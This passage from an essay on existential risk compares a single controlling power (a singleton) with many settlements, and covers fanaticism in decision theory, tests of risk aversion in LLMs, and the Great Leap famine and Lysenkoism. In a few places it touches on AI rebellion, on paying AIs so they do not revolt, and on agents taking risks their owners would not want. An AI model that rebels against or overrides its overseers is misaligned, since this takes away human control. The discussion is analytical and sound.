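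A singleton could not so easily deal with what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default outcome. Even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they would wrongly believe the benefits outweighed the harms, and a singleton could make the same mistake by itself. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into strange matter.

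A singleton might be less likely to make a catastrophic mistake, because it has more time. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead given a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. A singleton would have had no rival to fear, so it could have finished the study.

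Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that global governance would create a single point of failure, and he gave a similar warning about singletons in 2005.

His argument covers far more than uncontainable hazards, because he counts as devastation any event that kills 15 percent of the world's population or halves world output for more than a decade. A bomb that anybody can build destroys one city at a time, so the danger comes from the number of bombers. Policing and distant settlements would both give some protection against that. Only central control, or a very reliable agreement among all the parties, protects against a hazard that a single person can trigger and nobody can outrun.

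### Why more settlements could mean more danger

Stone argues that settling other stars without extremely effective governance makes a galaxy-wide catastrophe almost inevitable. Messages between stars take years or longer, so settlements would govern themselves and gradually diverge. Any of them might trigger a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. He thinks the most likely motive would be to end enormous suffering. If each of n settlements has a chance p of triggering a catastrophe in a century, the chance that none does so for t centuries is (1 − p)^(nt), which approaches zero as n or t grows.

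Toby Ord, who wrote *Probing the Improbable* with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, argued in a comment on Stone's essay that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total near 1 percent per century, each system would have to keep its own risk to about one in ten trillion. Ord thinks getting a single civilisation's risk down to 1 percent might not be hard, but he is much less sure about one in ten trillion. The problem would remain even if every settlement were well intentioned and coordinated, because more settlements also mean more chances for an accident.

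Ord suspects that adding people does not add risk the way adding governments does, because the safety of a well-governed star system need not depend on its most irresponsible citizen. On this view, risk depends on the number of self-governing places, and a singleton would have only one.

One objection is that the chances of catastrophe in different settlements are not independent. Michael St Jules compared them to tosses of a coin that may have heads on both sides. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, a trillion settlements are as safe from it as one. So if there is a 50 percent chance that no uncontainable hazard exists, the probability of an uncontainable catastrophe cannot exceed 50 percent, however many settlements there are. Stone replied that a civilisation could not tell a two-headed coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999 percent of the time. He is right, and this is a reason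 for caution, but it does not make the catastrophe inevitable. Stone later explained that "probably" in his title meant just over 50 percent.

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, expects people to solve the problem before it becomes serious, because interstellar settlement is slow and very capable AI will probably arrive first. He also leans towards thinking that defence beats attack between stars, because an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny, distant target that can dodge by moving unpredictably. Dodging helps against lasers and fast projectiles but not against vacuum decay, which Finnveden considers especially worrying.

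Jelle Donders suggested that settlers might escape by travelling in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, since the distance between them would grow at almost twice that speed. Dan Keys pointed out that under special relativity their speed relative to each other would still be below the speed of light. Two ships leaving Earth in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light have a relative speed of only about 94 percent of it, so a signal or a bubble from one can still reach the other. Only the expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach. Donders then pictured the survivors as a "thin spherical shell" fleeing ahead of the bubble. A ship travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light with a 100-light-year head start would stay ahead for about 10,000 years, as long as it never stopped.

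A singleton also cannot control what happens outside its domain. Stone argues that if other civilisations exist, one of them will probably trigger a catastrophe that reaches us. Joseph Chu replied that other civilisations have had billions of years to do so, and we are still here. This suggests that they are absent, careful or unable to do it, though the inference is weakened by the fact that we could only observe a history in which we survived.

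### How many centres are safest?

A simple model brings the two kinds of hazard together. Suppose that each of n independent centres has a chance p per century of triggering an uncontainable catastrophe and a chance q of suffering a local one, and that surviving centres rebuild any that are lost. The total hazard per century is then approximately

np + q^n

This is the earlier formula for backup sites that can each start a shared accident, so adding centres raises the first term and lowers the second. In the table, p is one in a million and q is 1 percent.

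| Centres | Uncontainable (np) | All fail locally (q^n) | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-2 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 4.01 × 10^-6 |
| 10 | 10^-5 | 10^-20 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

Three centres are best, but only slightly better than four, because a fourth adds one in a million to the first term and removes 0.99 in a million from the second. Ord used the same model with a local risk of 10 percent and found that about six centres were best. With a million planets, the total risk in his model rises to about 63 percent per century.

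Even if p were a million times smaller, the best number of centres would rise only from three to six. Local hazards therefore justify a handful of independent centres, but never the billions that would fill a galaxy. People may have other reasons to settle that many worlds, but after the first few centres, more redundancy adds very little safety.

Suppose that one fault shared by all the centres, such as a flaw in a common program, has a chance s per century of destroying them together. The total becomes np + q^n + s. If s is one in 10,000, three centres are still best, but the total rises from 4 in a million to 104 in a million. With ten centres it would be 110 in a million, so the number of centres now makes little difference. The singleton would reduce the risk far more by making its centres less alike than by changing their number.

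That remedy has a drawback, because similarity between centres affects the two terms in opposite ways. Centres that think alike tend to fail together, which makes local hazards worse. But they also tend to make the same choice about a dangerous experiment, so having many of them doesn't make a reckless exception much more likely than having one. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Jordan Stone, 2026) covers the extreme case in a footnote. If every star system ran the same program, the chance that somebody would start a galactic catastrophe would be very close to either zero or one.

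The next table compares three arrangements, with the same values of p and q and no separate shared fault. Under a single policy on uncontainable hazards, all the centres make the same choice, so the first term is p instead of np.

| Arrangement | Formula | 3 centres | 1 million centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in everything | np + q^n | 4 × 10^-6 | 63 percent |
| Identical in everything | p + q | 1 percent | 1 percent |
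| One policy on uncontainable hazards, independent otherwise | p + q^n | 2 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 |

On these numbers, three independent powers are about 2,500 times safer than a singleton made of identical centres. The ranking reverses at about 10,000 centres, where np equals q. The mixed arrangement is always best, but with three centres it only halves the risk. The safety case for a single controller is therefore weak for a domain with a few centres and very strong for one that fills a galaxy.

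All of this assumes that one central policy is as likely to be wrong as the policy of any one independent power. Rivalry raises p for independent powers by pushing them towards rash experiments, as in Teller's case. But p also rises for a singleton, because it has no foreign critics who might tell it that its policy is wrong. Nobody has measured either effect.

### One policy with independent centres

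A singleton could try to get both benefits by forbidding a short list of experiments everywhere and leaving its centres to manage everything else separately. Ord had long favoured a similar arrangement for human settlements, with a common constitution that rules out things such as hostile acts and preparing advanced weapons.

In a follow-up, Stone asks what would have to change for such a scheme to work. He argues that a galactic catastrophe becomes inevitable when settlements are numerous, have divergent goals and are powerful enough to cause one. Removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger. His estimate of the chance that such hazards are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent.

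A government could cap the resources each settlement controls below the amount needed to trigger a catastrophe. Nobody knows what that amount is, for example whether triggering vacuum decay would take the energy of one star, a hundred stars or a galaxy. The cap would also have to leave each settlement with enough to rebuild the others, or having many settlements would no longer protect against local hazards.

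A cap needs an enforcer, which would be the only agent with enough resources to cause the disaster. Stone lists this among the scheme's risks, along with corruption and drifting values. In the model, an enforcer with a chance e per century of causing an uncontainable catastrophe replaces np with e, so it improves safety only if e is below np. With three centres, an enforcer more than three times as dangerous as an ordinary centre increases the risk. With a billion centres, almost any enforcer would reduce it. Settlements could instead agree to unite against any that broke the cap, but Stone expects that among billions, some would eventually pool their resources and ignore it.

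Other proposals reduce the number of settlements able to do harm. Ord suggests that most could be uninhabited stations that collect energy, peaceful low-technology societies, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. Only the capable settlements would then count towards the first term of the model. However, a society without advanced technology might also be unable to rebuild the others, so it would add little to the second term.

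Stone thinks the danger from divergence might largely disappear if advanced civilisations converge on the same moral truths, or at least on not risking everyone's destruction. This would remove deliberate attacks and much recklessness, but not mistakes. A thousand settlements that all abhor vacuum decay could still disagree about whether a particular machine would cause it, and the most optimistic would build the machine. It would be worse still if they all accepted the same false theory of physics.

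### What light-speed delay does

On Earth, a central controller could review every dangerous experiment as it came up. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a settlement there would wait more than eight years for an answer. Across the whole galaxy, a question and its reply could take about 200,000 years. Settlers would therefore have to take any ban with them, and AI monitors on each ship could perhaps enforce it, as one commenter proposed. Stone adds that the home system could send updates as it learned of new dangers, but notes that this would create a single point of failure.

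A built-in ban covers only the dangers its designers knew about when the ships left. Stone assumes he can name fewer than half of the possible galactic catastrophes. Suppose the home system discovers a new one, and each of a million unwarned settlements has a one-in-a-million chance per century of trying the fatal experiment. On average, one would try it every century, while the warning would take hundreds of centuries to reach them all. A stricter rule would forbid any experiment that creates conditions unknown in nature until the home system approves it. That would be much safer, but distant settlements would do almost no new physics.

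Some commenters hoped that distant settlements could cooperate without exchanging messages, if each could predict the others' actions by simulating them. This would work best between settlements with nearly identical minds, but those settlements are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Controllers have to interpret even a fixed rule, and if the singleton gives each settlement a different kind of controller to avoid shared faults, they may interpret it differently. One might class a new device as merely a large accelerator when the others would have classed it as forbidden. With a million settlements, the most permissive interpretation will be very permissive, and the unilateralist's curse returns. The singleton could reduce this danger by putting several differently designed controllers in each settlement and requiring all of them to approve any doubtful experiment. They would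 be close enough together to do this without delay.

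## Caution or gambling when the stakes are astronomical

Two controllers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to run an experiment. Suppose a singleton has designed a machine that might supply unlimited energy but might also destroy everything it controls. Nobody knows whether physics allows such a machine, but assume the singleton has estimated the danger correctly. Its choice then depends on how much it values unlimited energy compared with what it already has, and on how willing it is to take risks.

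### The case for waiting

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

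These numbers seem to call for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small part of the time available, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose a civilisation has a chance p of surviving to enjoy a period T. Waiting for a time d in order to raise that chance by Δp is worthwhile if

(p + Δp)(T − d) > pT

For small changes, this means Δp/p must exceed about d/T. If T is a billion years and p is close to one, a gain of one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years. Bostrom gives the same figure as a minimum. An online glossary entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that many writers use his title for the loss that extinction would cause. It suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay.

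The argument implies that the singleton should keep studying its machine for as long as study makes the machine appreciably safer. This assumes the singleton cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. If it valued each year 1 percent less than the year before, its whole future would be worth only about a hundred present years. Delaying everything by one year would reduce that value by 1 percent, so the singleton would accept almost a 1 percent risk of ruin to avoid the delay. Bostrom also notes that someone who cares only about people who already exist must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age while they wait.

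Bostrom compares getting a prize sooner with getting it later. If further study cannot make the machine any safer, the singleton must either run it or give up the prize for ever, and similar arithmetic can then favour gambling.

### Repeated double-or-nothing bets

Suppose the machine has a 51 percent chance of doubling the singleton's resources and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. If the singleton's goal is linear in resources, having twice as much is twice as good. The bet multiplies its expected resources by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so the singleton accepts. If it wins, the same bet again would raise its expected resources by another 2 percent, so it accepts again.

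After ten rounds, its expected resources have risen by 22 percent, because 1.02^10 is about 1.22. Its chance of having anything left is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. The expected value rises only because it has 1,024 times its original resources if it wins every round. After a hundred rounds, the expected value is about seven times the original, and the singleton's chance of having anything left is less than one in 10^29.

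The singleton has made no mistake at any step, judged by its own goals. But if the offers never end, it has no best plan. Stopping after any particular round is worse than stopping one round later, and never stopping leads to certain ruin.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler with a repeated advantage should bet to make his money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If he wins an even-money bet with probability p, he should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of what he has, which is 2 percent when p is 0.51. His typical fortune then grows by about 0.02 percent per round and doubles in about 3,500 rounds. He never loses everything because he stakes only part of his money each time.

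Kelly's rule is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, and having nothing is infinitely bad. If the machine's danger were local, a singleton could follow the rule by building it at a remote site that held 2 percent of its resources. If the danger could not be contained, as with vacuum decay, all of its resources would be at stake, and a singleton with logarithmic utility would refuse the bet however large the prize.

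This caution goes too far, because almost every action, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of ending in total ruin. Almost every option would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the singleton could not rank them. Adding a small constant to its resources before taking the logarithm would solve this problem, but then a large enough prize could again outweigh almost certain ruin.

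### Why one controller cannot spread its risk

Maximising expected value works well for a large group of independent bettors. If a million of them each played ten double-or-nothing rounds with a 51 percent chance of winning each round, about 1,190 would still have something, and the group's total wealth would almost certainly be within 10 percent of its expected value, which is 22 percent more than they started with. A singleton that staked its whole domain on the same ten rounds would be a single bettor, and would almost certainly end with nothing.

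Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, discusses an objection of this kind by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this matters when people choose for themselves. But he replies that when people try to improve the world, countless agents make separate decisions, so the group will eventually gain even from long shots. That reply does not apply to a singleton, because a singleton makes all the most important decisions in its domain and cannot make any more after it loses everything.

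Dividing its resources among separate sites would spread the risk only if the hazard were local.

A singleton might still see itself as one bettor among many if its goal covered the whole universe, including places it can never reach. Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the world contains infinitely many decision-makers. On that view, losing one domain would be a small loss in an enormous collection of bets. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related effect: an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose may move towards risk neutrality, because it is in effect choosing for all of them. If the singleton's gamble failed, the people in its own domain would still suffer the loss.

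### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any modest good that is guaranteed. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. For a system that maximises expected value and whose goal has no upper limit, V only has to be larger than v/ε. Such a system would take a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of success if the prize were big enough.

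Bostrom illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep his promise, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until it is large enough to make up for the low odds, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

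A singleton's own speculation could have the same effect as a mugger. If it considered billions of theories of physics, some would imply that running the machine brings unimaginable rewards, and the rewards might grow faster than the theories' probabilities shrink. Other theories would imply equally vast rewards for *not* running the machine, but there is no reason to expect the two sets to cancel exactly.

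Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive. He puts little weight on that objection because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities and often treat even a 1 percent chance as zero. He defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it leads to worse conclusions.

His first argument, from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. It seems better to have a 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives, and better again to accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. Repeating this trade eventually leaves almost no chance of saving anyone. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last option is better than the first.

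Wilkinson concedes that someone might reject one of these steps, but he argues that they must then accept one of two other oddities. Either their ranking of two gambles can change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, or an imperceptible difference in probability can matter more for them than any difference in the size of the prize.

The next argument concerns uncertainty about events that nobody can affect. Suppose someone judges options by the total value of all history, but is unsure how much good and bad happened in ancient Egypt. If they are unsure enough, a long shot can be more likely than a safe option to bring the total above any given level. They must then choose the long shot, even though they would not if they knew what had happened in Egypt.

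Wilkinson's last argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the long shot now, even though they know they would stop preferring it after further research, whatever that research found. He considers this deeply irrational.

The last two arguments require uncertainty in which extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. Wilkinson acknowledges that someone who knew enough about Egypt might not have such uncertainty. A singleton with good records of its own domain might not have it about that domain, but it could hardly rule out extreme amounts of value elsewhere in the universe.

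### A paradox with no comfortable answer

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a choice facing any theory of risk. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 99.8 percent, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

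Every theory must have at least one of three implications. The first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of enough happy years is better than any guaranteed number. The second, which they call timidity, is that one of the trades is not worth making, however much the prize grows. The third is that a series of improvements can end in something no better than where it began. They have little sympathy for the third, but find serious faults in the first two as well.

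One problem with recklessness comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore give up any prize they won for the chance to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a similar problem, because it must deny at least one of two principles. The first is that an option is better than an alternative if it is better than every possible result of that alternative. The second is that an option is at least as good as an alternative if it does at least as well whatever happens.

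Recklessness also leads to "infinity obsession". If a tiny chance of a huge finite payoff beats a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too. A reckless singleton that took "unlimited energy" literally would prefer any chance of getting it over any finite future. It might still not run the machine, because waiting might offer a better chance of an infinite payoff by another route.

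Fanaticism applies to bad outcomes as well. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to include the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A singleton that reasoned this way might choose the certain shutdown of its domain over a minute chance of astronomical suffering.

The extreme form of Bostrom's case for caution resembles the case for gambling on tiny probabilities. He argues that so much value is at stake in settling space that even the slightest effect on its probability outweighs any effect on its timing. A singleton that ignored tiny chances of enormous prizes might, for the same reason, ignore tiny chances of losing everything.

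### Three ways to avoid fanaticism

The simplest way is to give utility an upper limit. For example, let x be the singleton's resources in some fixed unit, and let the utility be

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

Utility is then 0 with no resources, 0.63 with one unit and 0.99995 with ten, and it never reaches 1. A singleton with one unit will still risk a lot for more, but with ten it has almost nothing to gain.

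A bounded goal leads to strange choices near its limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone for whom 10 billion years is already close to the limit will choose the first bet, giving up the chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery. If good things elsewhere in the universe count towards the limit, the value of helping people here also depends on what happens in distant galaxies.

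Bounded goals can still favor some long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good historical records but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is near the upper limit of value and a further improvement adds almost nothing. A small benefit that depends on the conspiracy being real may therefore count for more than a larger one that is almost certain. A singleton near its limit might similarly spend enormous resources on the remote possibility that its own records of success are false.

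Another response to fanaticism is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton has recently defended it. In its simple form, the rule fails because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. But the threshold is still arbitrary. If it is one in 100,000, the singleton will ignore a prize whose probability is just below that, but give up any certain good for a large enough prize whose probability is just above it.

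The rule is also dangerous for a system that takes many risks. A singleton that treats a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as zero may accept it every time, while the total risk grows. It could judge the series as one decision, but then its choices would depend on how it grouped the risks.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different approach in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent has a utility function u and a separate function r that expresses its attitude to risk. A gamble that pays y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p)u(y) instead of pu(y). If r(p) is p², the agent is cautious and gives a 51 percent chance a weight of only 0.26. At those odds, it refuses to stake everything on doubling its resources and accepts the gamble only if winning would multiply them by more than 3.8.

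This makes gambling harder to justify but does not rule it out. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory remains reckless unless u has an upper limit, because a large enough y can make up for any small r(p). If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking when the prize is more than a trillion times as good as what the agent would give up. Wilkinson mentions a different problem with such theories. They may recommend one thing when an agent makes several independent decisions separately and another when it chooses one strategy for all of them.

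Uncertainty about which theory is right makes fanaticism still harder to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent uses expected utility theory to handle its doubts about what is valuable, it will be reckless if it gives *any* probability to a reckless theory. A superintelligence that was 99 percent sure its goal had an upper limit could therefore gamble as if there were no limit.

### How the goal changes the choice

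The table shows how five kinds of goal would affect the choice if the machine would either multiply the singleton's resources by a thousand or destroy its domain. The singleton is assumed to maximise expected utility and start with one unit of resources unless otherwise stated.

| Form of goal | Example | Highest risk of ruin the singleton would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Keep a thousand planets habitable, which it already does | None |
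| Linear | Create as many happy lives as possible | 99.9 percent |
| Bounded | The utility function 1 − e^(−x) | 37 percent with one unit, 0.005 percent with ten |
| Dated | Produce as much as possible before the year 3000 | None if the prize would arrive after 3000; any risk if only the ruin would |
| Aimed at an infinite payoff | Make life continue for ever | Anything short of certainty, unless another option offers a better chance |

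A satiable goal is safe only once the singleton has achieved it. If the singleton had 900 habitable planets, counted anything below a thousand as failure and knew no safer way to reach a thousand, it would accept any risk short of certain ruin to get there. A goal with a deadline is dangerous for a different reason. The singleton has no motive to protect anything after the deadline.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* models agents that must stop when their resources run out. This threat can change how much risk they take, and can lead them to take risks that their owners would not want. A singleton with plenty of resources might therefore behave differently after a disaster had left it with very few.

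Greater intelligence alone would not make a singleton cautious or reckless. A more intelligent singleton might find a safer design for the machine, or notice that it is about to stake everything on a prize it barely needs. But it would still accept the 51 percent bet if it were a linear maximiser, and refuse if it were a satisfied system. It may also encounter arguments like Wilkinson's, which could persuade it to gamble more. People who have studied these arguments for years still disagree about what a rational agent should do.

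### Measuring the risk attitudes of AI models

Researchers have started to measure the risk attitudes of current AI models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how dangerous a model believes a situation to be from how much danger it will accept. This matters for a singleton because better knowledge of physics would correct its beliefs about the danger but might not change how much danger it will accept.

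Most tests use lotteries with imaginary money. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave two OpenAI models demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict those people's choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the people had made. Predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. The experiment tested how the models predict people's choices, which may differ from the choices the models would make themselves. Newer models have since replaced both.

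Researchers can also change these risk attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that steered models towards or away from risk, and introduces a set of lottery choices for measuring the effect more precisely. Because these attitudes can be adjusted, somebody has to choose them. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines how designers should do so when people's own attitudes vary so much, and what limits they should impose.

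### Training for caution

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50 percent chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, it might accept a small, reliable payment instead of attempting a risky rebellion. Forethought suggests about ten cents a day could be enough.

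The proposal is meant for systems that people can still stop. Forethought acknowledges that the condition for such deals isn't met when an AI is powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success. A singleton would have nobody to fear and wouldn't need payment. But if it stayed risk-averse as it grew more powerful, it would have less reason to risk what it already controls for more energy.

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether training can produce this kind of caution. Their target was the utility function

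u(x) = −e^(−αx)

with x in dollars and α equal to 0.01. It has the same shape as the bounded function above. An agent with this utility values a 50 percent chance of $100 at about $38, so it takes the certain $40. Yet it prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a certain $5. It would accept a 51 percent double-or-nothing bet only when the stake was below about $4.

The researchers wrote a description of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put this description in the instructions of copies of four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each copy acted as a teacher, and the researchers trained the original model to respond as its teacher would, without giving it the description.

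In one test, a model with $70,000 in the bank had to choose between two gambles. The first offered an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If it lost either gamble, it would lose all $70,000. The second gamble's expected gain is about 48 times as large, but the first has higher expected utility under the target utility function because the chance of losing everything is smaller.

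Training made the models more cautious, though the Gemma models learned the character more readily than the Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over well from money to computing time, but less well to lives saved or to money for somebody else. This is a serious limitation because a benevolent singleton's largest gambles would concern other people's lives. Dhoot and colleagues also report that an earlier study, by Zhang and others, found only partial transfer from low stakes to astronomically high ones. All the stakes in these experiments were imaginary.

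Training made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question in a set designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. It also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. If the same thing happened in a singleton, it might accept less risk for a given prize but be less willing to wait while it studied the danger. Bostrom's argument favors waiting in such cases.

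## Errors of unchecked human governments

Nobody has observed a singleton, so people who doubt that one could govern safely often point to dictators. A dictator can silence critics at home, and some have done enormous harm through policies they expected to succeed. The most useful cases are policies that failed by the ruler's own standards. Mao Zedong and Joseph Stalin both wanted larger harvests, but both enforced ideas that hurt crop production.

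### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the state by then controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food. It had banned private grain stores and private trade, it fed peasants in communal kitchens, and it prevented them from moving elsewhere, so people had only the state to rely on if a harvest failed.

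Local officials competed to announce record crops because their superiors rewarded good news. The Chinese government claimed a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, nearly double the roughly 200 million it later admitted. The state's share of the harvest rose by about a quarter in 1958 and by more than another quarter in 1959, even though the 1959 harvest was about 15 percent smaller per person.

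In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated it at a party meeting in Lushan, dismissed Peng and began a purge that reached millions of party members. The leadership had started to relax some policies earlier that year, but after the purge an official who reported hunger risked the same punishment as Peng.

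Famine deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine only in 1961, when it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing grain after years of exporting it. By Meng and colleagues' estimate of what a person needs to survive, those reserves could have kept about 370 million people alive for a year.

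Estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward famine include 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981), 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) and 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, while people needed about 800 to stay alive. A shortage of food therefore does not explain the deaths. The food was distributed badly, and death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

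Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from productive regions and set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could starve the people on the best farmland. In the example, the state takes everything it expects a region to harvest above 200 kg per person.

| Grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
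| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest, 30 percent lower | 280 kg | 175 kg |
| Left to eat | 80 kg | 125 kg |

The productive region ends up with less food than the poor region, even though it grows more. Its 80 kg provides about 790 calories a day, just below the survival level, while the poor region gets about 1,230. If the regions have equal populations, the average is still enough to keep everybody alive.

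Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Even if every official had reported honestly, the quotas would have been wrong, because the state could not change them quickly when the harvest fell short. Since officials had falsified many of the figures, the researchers also reconstructed production from data such as weather, soil and land area, and found the same pattern.

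Political ambition may have worsened China's Great Leap famine. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below and had more to gain from promotion. It reported that excess grain collection was about 3 percent higher under alternate members, and that political rank explained nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that it might contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared officials close to the dividing line between the two ranks and again found that rank affected how much grain they collected, but it is not independent confirmation because Kung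 co-wrote the disputed article. Ambitious officials may well have taken more grain than cautious ones, but nobody has reliably measured how many people died because of it.

The Chinese government learned from the famine. It reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965 and abandoned its most extreme policies. The harvest per person later fell by 5 to 10 percent several times without causing another famine. China made these changes under the same party and leader, which counts against the idea that an unchecked government cannot correct itself. China also had hundreds of millions of survivors and foreign countries willing to sell it grain.

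### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became famous in the late 1920s for chilling moist seeds of winter wheat so that farmers could sow them in spring. The technique was real, though not new. Lysenko later claimed that plants pass on such changes to their descendants, and he denied that genes exist. Geneticists needed about ten years to breed a new variety of wheat, but Lysenko promised one in less than three.

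Lysenko supported his claims largely with questionnaires that collective farms filled in, not with controlled trials. Farm managers had good reason to report success, as Chinese officials later had. Stalin liked the theory, which suited the hope that a socialist state could quickly remake nature. He personally edited Lysenko's most important speech.

Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, had built one of the world's largest seed collections. The police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. The police shot several other geneticists, including Solomon Levit and Georgii Karpechenko. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. After that, criticizing his views was treated as disloyalty to the party. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and by the usual estimate about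 3,000 biologists lost their posts.

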